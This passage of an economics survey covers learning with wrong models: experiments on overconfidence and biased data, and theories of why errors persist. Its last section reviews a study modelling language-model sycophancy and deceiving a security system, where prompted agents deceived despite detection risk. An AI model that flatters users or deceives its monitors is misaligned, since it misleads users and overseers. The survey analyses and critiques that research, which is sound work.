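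Feedback can correct an answer without correcting the model behind it. At the end of the first experiment, all the students were given the numbers for a new problem, with 95 successes and a test that was right 85 per cent of the time. Of those who had also known the numbers before, 25 per cent neglected the base rate, compared with 47 per cent of those who had not. But that first group's average answer after a negative test was still 41 per cent, when the correct answer was 77. In *Mental Models and Transfer Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2023) studied people who had learned from feedback to raise their estimates after good news and lower them after bad news. When the numbers changed, only half of them still did so.

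### Data that depend on choices

A buyer who learns the value only of what she buys gets data shaped by her own choices. Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, created a problem of this kind in the laboratory. Participants' choices gave them useful but biased information, because they could not see some of the factors that determined the results. A participant who understood the bias had enough data to correct for it.

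Esponda and Vespa found that almost nobody fully corrected for the bias in the data, but behaviour was far from random. Participants' choices followed a threshold, which in round 100 averaged 2.26 with biased data and 1.88 in a version of the task without the bias. Among participants whose thresholds had settled, the averages were 2.29 and 1.90. These figures are from the *Supplement to “Endogenous sample selection”* (Esponda and Vespa, 2018).

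Slow learning is an unlikely explanation, because the gap was just as large among people who had stopped changing their behaviour. They also had the evidence they needed, unlike players in a self-confirming equilibrium. The result fits the theory's claim that people take selected data at face value and settle on the wrong action. But the experiment can't rule out a simple heuristic, because someone who just averages what she sees makes the same mistake as someone who fits a wrong model by Bayes' rule.

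### Overconfident learners

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested the loop between actions and beliefs directly. In 2017, 171 men, mostly students at the University of Bonn, took an IQ test. A week later they estimated how they had ranked and then tried to guess hidden numbers between −10 and 10. Each man had six numbers to guess and four attempts at each. His payoff rose and fell with

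28.6 × rank + number − 0.48 × |guess − number|

where rank runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A disappointing payoff could mean that his rank was low, that the number was low or that his guess was far off. This is the same problem as that of the overconfident policymaker studied by Heidhues and colleagues, who can't separate her ability from the state of the economy.

Suppose the number is 0 and a man overrates his rank by 0.1. His first guess is 0, and his result is 2.86 points lower than he expects. If he never doubts his rank, he concludes that the number is about −2. He guesses −2, which is further from the truth, so his result gets worse and he moves to −3 and then −4. He would settle at about −5, where his results match his expectations. Participants had tables showing which combinations of rank and number fitted each result, so they didn't need to do the arithmetic.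 They were free to change their minds about their rank.

For three of the six numbers, the men got new feedback after every guess. For the other three, the feedback depended only on the first guess, which removed the loop between guesses and feedback. The table shows how far the 79 overconfident men's guesses had moved from their first guesses, relative to the true number.

| | New feedback after every guess | Feedback on the first guess only |
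|---|---|---|
| Second guess | −3.7 | −3.4 |
| Third guess | −4.2 | −3.0 |
| Fourth guess | −4.5 | −3.0 |

More information made their beliefs less accurate. Inattention would not have this effect, and slow learning should still move people towards the truth. The men who overrated themselves also tended to have low test scores, but poor reasoning can't explain the difference between the columns, because the same men appear in both.

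The theory predicts a different path for people who underrate themselves. Their first results are better than they expected, so they guess too high, but the bad guess then lowers their results and they move back toward the right number. The 79 underconfident men guessed about 3.1 too high on the second attempt and 1.7 too high on the third. The 13 men who had judged their rank correctly found the number almost at once.

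The effect was smaller than predicted. On average, the overconfident men should have reached −7.8 by the fourth guess and −8.4 in equilibrium, but they reached only −4.5. One reason is that many of them did come to doubt their ability. They overrated their rank by an average of 29 percentage points before the task and 17 points after it, and 18 per cent of them ended up with an accurate estimate. When Götte and Kozakiewicz allowed for these changes in belief, the model explained 74 per cent of the variation in the third and fourth guesses, up from 52 per cent. But this is an easier test, because they inferred the changes from the second guesses.

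In 2018 they repeated the experiment with 155 men whose payoffs depended on another person's rank. Men who overrated that person's rank were more willing to lower their estimate, and their last guesses were on average 1.1 closer to the number. This supports Heidhues and colleagues' assumption that people cling to beliefs about their own ability in particular, but not the assumption that people never revise those beliefs.

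This study comes closest of all these to testing the equilibrium itself, because it compares behaviour with a path and end point calculated in advance. It confirms the direction of learning and the role of feedback, but four guesses are too few to show whether beliefs would have stayed at the end point or whether the men would eventually have discovered their true rank.

Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020), in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, tested the same theory and found no such learning. Their 189 online participants took five short tests, which a computer marked harshly by counting only half of the correct answers. They knew that the computer counted a fixed share but not what that share was. After each test they bid for a chance to take another test with fair marking. The bid showed how many answers they thought they could get right, and so how harsh they thought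 the marking was.

After the first test, overconfident participants behaved as if the computer counted 31 per cent of their correct answers, and the others as if it counted 76 per cent. After the fifth test, the figures were 31 and 72 per cent. The theory predicts that overconfident people become more pessimistic with each test, but the implied percentage fell by an average of only 0.3 points per test, which could easily be due to chance.

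Marray and colleagues conclude that overconfident people hold gloomier beliefs, but not because of how they learn. Their result is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. The overconfident worker's estimate of the return fell by 0.33 after his first batch of results and by only 0.05 after that. The experiment could rule out only a later fall of more than about 5 percentage points, so it could barely detect a fall as small as the worker's. The gap after the first test isn't strong evidence for the theory either. The researchers calculated each belief by dividing a participant's mark by the score she thought she deserved, so anyone who overrated her score would automatically seem to think the marking harsh.

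Overconfidence can also result from mistaken learning. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, propose that investors judge their skill by the gains and losses they have realised, rather than by the performance of their whole portfolio. Suppose half of an investor's ten shares have risen and half have fallen by the same amount. If she sells four winners and one loser, four of her five sales are profitable, although she chose shares no better than chance. Gödker and colleagues found that customers of a Dutch bank and participants in experiments who sold more often at a gain were overconfident about their investment ability. This supports the idea that people's actions shape the data from which they learn, but it doesn't test an equilibrium, which would also require their overconfidence to sustain the habit of selling winners.

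## Whether players would give up a wrong model

Many of the men in Götte and Kozakiewicz's experiment lowered their opinion of their own ability. A player in a Berk-Nash equilibrium can't make such a correction if her subjective model excludes it. She updates her beliefs about the parameters as data arrive, but she never changes the set of hypotheses she considers. The main objection to the theory is that a real person might notice that none of her hypotheses explains her data and think of a new one.

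The monopolist has strong reason to give up her model. At a price of 10, she expects to sell 6.67 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Her model implies that sales of 2 units or fewer should occur less than once in 600,000 periods, but they occur half the time. The overconfident worker has no such reason, because his output matches his forecasts.

Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge in their 2026 chapter that the theory takes players' models as given and assumes players never suspect those models are wrong. They find this natural when people don't recognise their own bias, but less natural when people know their models are approximations. This raises the questions of which wrong models last and how someone who doubts her own model should act.

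### Switching to a model that fits better

*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba 2021) studies a person who uses one model at a time but keeps a rival in mind. She updates her belief and chooses her actions within her current model, as a Bayesian player would. After each period she also calculates the Bayes factor, which is the probability of all her data under the rival divided by their probability under her current model. Each probability is an average over the model's hypotheses, weighted by her initial belief. If the Bayes factor exceeds a fixed threshold above 1, she switches to the rival, and she may later switch back. A model persists against a rival if there is a positive probability that, from some period on, she always uses it.

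The monopolist would soon switch models if the rival model were the true demand curve, 42 − 4p. When she charges 10 and sells 2 units, that result is about 54,000 times as probable under the true curve as under her equilibrium belief.

Ba calls a model globally robust if it can persist against every possible rival, including the truth. Such a model must eventually predict the player's data as well as the truth does, so it needs a self-confirming equilibrium. Ba proved that a model is globally robust if and only if it has such an equilibrium and a player who never considers another model has a positive probability of settling into it.

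This result holds only if the player starts out nearly convinced of the equilibrium belief. Suppose the overconfident worker considers a hundred possible returns equally likely, including the equilibrium value of 0.618, and switches if the Bayes factor exceeds 20. He will switch even if he makes his equilibrium effort throughout. Because 99 per cent of his initial belief is in returns that fit badly, a rival model that gives the true probabilities from the start ends up with a Bayes factor of about 100. If he had initially given 0.618 a probability of at least 5 per cent, the Bayes factor could never have exceeded 20 at that effort.

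Restricting people to small changes in their models doesn't let more models survive. If a model isn't globally robust, mixing a little of the truth into its predictions produces a rival that is almost the same and fits better. More models survive if the rivals must also have the same mathematical form, so that someone who assumes a straight demand line considers only other straight lines. A Berk-Nash equilibrium that isn't self-confirming can then last, provided that no small change in the parameters improves the fit. The monopolist's equilibrium fails even this test, because an intercept slightly above 40 would fit her sales better.

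Ba's results suggest that some errors are more likely to last than their opposites. An investor who is extremely pessimistic about the stock market stays out of it and never sees evidence against her view, while an extreme optimist trades and learns. Overconfidence is also more likely to last than underconfidence, because an underconfident person's new results keep reversing the changes in her belief, making it harder for her to settle on one that matches her data.

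Considering more rival models doesn't always help. If their number is unlimited, one may fit the early data by luck, and a person may abandon even the true model. Ba's conclusions still hold if the number of rivals is limited and the threshold is high enough relative to that limit.

### Overlooking the evidence

Ba's player checks her model against everything that has happened to her. In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2018) suggest that people are more selective. Their paper responds to the common criticism that people should recognise a mistake after seeing things they thought unlikely. In their framework, a person rejects her theory if what she notices is implausible enough, but she ignores or forgets information that is unimportant under that theory.

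The fully cursed buyer shows how a player could keep a wrong model by recording only what she thinks she needs. She thinks an object's asking price is unrelated to its value, so she believes she needs only the frequency of each price and the average value of all objects to choose her bid. She can tally prices and values separately and forget which value went with which price. These tallies are consistent with her theory, but a record of each object's price and value together would immediately show that it is wrong.

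The same defence doesn't work for the monopolist. To fit her demand curve, she has to remember how often she charged each price, her total sales and her total revenue. With only two prices, these totals are enough to work out her average sales at each one. So her theory gives her no reason to discard the evidence against it, although she might still never compare those averages with her fitted curve.

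The inattentive students in the 200-round experiment support this account only partly, because a short message was enough to remove most of their error.

### Errors that survive competition

Wrong models might also last because the people who hold them do well. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) study a population in which each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and models that lead to better actions become more common. They ask what happens to a Berk-Nash equilibrium when a few people ("mutants") start to use a wider model.

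In the earlier case, monopolists pool their records, and one in 36 charges 10 while the rest charge 2. If a few mutants allow the intercept to be as high as 40.3 instead of 40, the curve that best fits the pooled data under their model is 40.3 − 3.43p, which predicts revenue of 66.9 at the low price and 59.7 at the high one. The mutants therefore always charge 2 and earn 68, while the others average 66.67, so the wider model spreads. The same would happen however slightly the mutants raised the limit.

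A better fit can also lead to a worse action, and then the old equilibrium survives. Suppose farmers put two sacks of fertiliser on a field and harvest 8 tonnes on average. A third sack would damage the crop and reduce the harvest to 6. The farmers expect 7 tonnes from two sacks and 6 from three, so they choose correctly despite their error. Mutants also consider the hypothesis that every sack adds 4 tonnes. They adopt it because it predicts the usual harvest of 8 exactly, but when they use three sacks in the hope of 12 tonnes, they get 6, so their model doesn't spread.

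Fudenberg and Lanzani distinguish mutations to a nearby model, such as the slightly higher intercept, from mutations that drop a qualitative restriction, such as the assumption that two things are independent. The fully cursed buyer who sees every price and value assumes that price and value are independent. If she dropped this assumption, she would learn how they are related and earn more than twice as much, so her error would be unlikely to survive this kind of competition.

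In games, a wrong model can displace a correct one. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) considers a society in which people with two different models meet in pairs and can tell which model the other uses. Each person believes the best-fitting hypothesis in her own model and acts on it. An established model is stable against a new one if its users earn at least as much as the new model's users whenever the new model is rare enough.

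The price-setting example shows how a newcomer with a wrong model can win. Suppose a firm sells M − 2p + q units on average, where p is its own price, q is its competitor's price, and M is the market size, which is equally likely to be 12 or 20. Firms with a correct model charge M/3 when they meet each other. The newcomer thinks that its sales are θ − 1.75p, whatever its competitor charges, and learns θ separately in each market.

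| Firm's model | Profit when M = 12 | Profit when M = 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 32.0 | 88.9 | 60.4 |
| Sales are θ − 1.75p, with θ learned from data | 32.1 | 89.3 | 60.7 |
| Sales are always 15 − 1.75p | 32.1 | 75.0 | 53.6 |

The newcomer wrongly thinks that its competitor doesn't matter, and this mistake makes it behave as if it had committed to a price in advance. If it raises its price by 1, it loses two sales directly. The competitor responds by raising its own price by 1/4, which gives the newcomer back a quarter of a sale, so the net loss is 1.75 sales. The newcomer therefore unknowingly charges what a firm would charge if it deliberately steered its competitor. He and Libgober compare this kind of error to an "illusion of control".

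The third firm has the same misconception but doesn't learn, so it charges too little in the larger market. Under conditions that He and Libgober identify, no fixed belief about the game can outperform a correct model, but a wrong model that allows learning can.

A wrong model that succeeds when rare need not take over completely. Once the mistaken firms are common, they mostly meet each other. In the smaller market, they then charge 4.36 and earn 33.3 each. A rare firm with a correct model earns 33.5 against them, so neither model can displace the other. He and Libgober find that analogy-based and correct reasoning can also coexist in the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let the total payoff grow.

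A model's success can also depend on how common it is. Its users may do worse than everyone else in every kind of match while they are rare, but better on average once they are the majority. This can happen because they learn from their matches, and playing each other may lead them to more profitable beliefs.

Both evolutionary theories explain why an error might be common, but not why a person who has evidence against her model would keep it. The newcomer firm has no such evidence while it is rare, because its sales match its forecasts exactly in each market. But the farmers see such evidence every year, when they expect 7 tonnes and harvest 8.

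### Players who doubt their own models

People might also keep a model while suspecting that it is wrong. In 2025 Giacomo Lanzani studied a decision maker who fears that none of the hypotheses she considers is true and tries to protect herself against that possibility. Her fear grows when her hypotheses explain the data badly and fades when they explain it well. A monopolist of this kind would become cautious, because her sales at the high price are far from her forecasts. The overconfident worker's model is just as wrong, but he would have no reason to worry because it fits what he sees.

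Formenti, whose thesis appeared in 2026, builds caution into the definition of equilibrium. A player has one or more conjectures about how the others play and treats them as approximations. Let U(a, α) be her expected payoff from action a if the others' actions have the distribution α. Given a conjecture q, she values the action at

min [U(a, α) + c(α, q)]

where the minimum is over all possible distributions α. The penalty c(α, q) is zero if α equals q and positive otherwise. She therefore considers what could go wrong if q were false, but gives less weight to distributions further from it. If she has several conjectures, she combines these values into one.

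In a self-confirming equilibrium under model misspecification, every action a player takes must be the best one by this cautious standard, and each of her conjectures must predict exactly the feedback she gets from that action. The second condition reflects Formenti's criticism that players in a Berk-Nash equilibrium may hold beliefs that their own feedback refutes and show no awareness that their models could be wrong.

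Caution can remove even a Nash equilibrium. In one of Formenti's examples, a woman can take a safe payoff of 1/2 or bet that a man will go left, which pays 1 if he does and nothing if he doesn't. He gets 1 if he goes left when she bets or right when she doesn't, and otherwise nothing. In the Nash equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probabilities. Suppose she knows that he goes left half the time, but her penalty for considering another probability p is (p − 1/2)². She then values the bet at the minimum of

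p + (p − 1/2)²

which is 1/4, at p = 0. The safe payoff is still worth 1/2, so she won't bet. With penalties of this form for both players, she is willing to randomise only if he goes left three quarters of the time.

Her conjecture is correct in this example and she sees his action after every round, yet she remains cautious. Lanzani's decision maker would worry less as the same conjecture kept fitting her data. Formenti does not model how players learn, but suggests that Lanzani's work might help. The thesis proves that an equilibrium exists if the penalties vary continuously or are proportional to KL divergence. It also shows that less informative feedback can add equilibria but never removes any, because players can rule out fewer conjectures.

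Formenti's concept rules out the monopolist's beliefs, but it doesn't predict what she would believe instead if she couldn't think of a better demand curve. Berk-Nash equilibrium does predict what she would believe, provided she keeps relying on the curves she has.

### Language models as players with wrong models

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses Berk-Nash equilibrium and the related idea of rationalizability to explain why language models keep misbehaving despite training. One example is sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong. Developers often train language models on human ratings, and people may rate an answer highly because it agrees with them.

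In the simplest version of their theory, an agent either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects him. Agreement wins approval with probability pS and correction with probability pH. The agent wrongly assumes that these probabilities add up to one, so that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, correction does so with probability 1 − θ. It can't represent a world in which people usually approve of both. If it agrees in a share π of cases, the best fit is

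θ = π pS + (1 − π)(1 − pH)

and it prefers to agree if θ is above 1/2. Four cases show what can happen.

| pS | pH | θ if it always agrees | θ if it always corrects | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Always corrects |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Always agrees |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Either habit can last |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Keeps switching |

An agent with the right model would correct the user in every case except the second. The mistaken agent is certain to settle on honesty only if people approve of honesty more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. It isn't enough for them to approve of honesty more often than agreement. The last case has a mixed equilibrium in which the agent agrees a quarter of the time. Xu and colleagues describe this case as having no Berk-Nash equilibrium, but that is true only of single actions.

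Xu and colleagues use the same equations to explain hallucination as a choice between a truthful answer and a fluent false one. The boundary at 1/2 comes from the assumption that the two probabilities add up to one, and a different mistaken assumption would put it elsewhere.

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without training them. In each round a user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the language model chose whether to agree or correct the user. Each prompt contained the last ten rounds of choices and scores, and an instruction to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score". They tested 100 combinations of pS and pH, with ten runs of 50 rounds for each.

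The results broadly matched the table. The language models rarely agreed when only correction usually worked, and almost always agreed when only agreement usually worked. When both usually worked, the models' behaviour varied widely, and in some runs they stuck with agreement. They switched most often when both usually failed.

These patterns don't show that the language models held the theory's wrong model, which Xu and colleagues assumed they had acquired in earlier training. A learner that estimates the two approval rates separately could behave in much the same way if it remembers only ten rounds and always picks the action with the higher estimate. It may never try the second action if both usually win approval, and it soon gives up on each in turn if both usually fail.

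A better test would use histories that lead the two kinds of learner to make different choices. Suppose the prompt shows eight agreements, six of them approved, and two corrections, both approved. The mistaken agent would estimate θ at 0.6 and agree. A learner that kept separate estimates would see approval rates of 75 per cent for agreeing and 100 per cent for correcting, and would correct the user.

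In a second experiment, the language model could report honestly each round for 10 points or try to deceive a security system, gaining 100 points if it succeeded and losing 100 if the system caught it. Deception earns more than honesty on average if the risk of being caught is below 45 per cent. In the theory, an agent that can imagine only lower risks always deceives, however often the system catches it, and one that can imagine only higher risks never does. If an agent can imagine both, honesty can last because the agent never learns the true risk while it reports honestly.

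Xu and colleagues created these three kinds of agent by giving the language models different instructions. The "overconfident" agents deceived almost every time, even when the system was nearly certain to catch them. The "pessimistic" ones almost never did, even when there was no risk. The third group deceived less as the risk rose, but often still deceived when it was above 45 per cent.

Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should make agents unable to form the beliefs that justify unsafe actions, instead of relying on rewards and penalties. But the researchers had told the overconfident agents in their prompt that the risk was below 10 per cent and that they "rarely update this belief, even after failures". The agents' persistence may show only that they followed instructions, so it is weak evidence that a learner would keep a wrong model that its own data contradicted. The researchers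 told the third group to estimate the risk from the frequency of failures and keep the estimate between 10 and 60 per cent. Since these agents saw only the last ten rounds, a run of honest choices could remove every record of being caught from their view, which may be why some of them kept trying dishonest ones.
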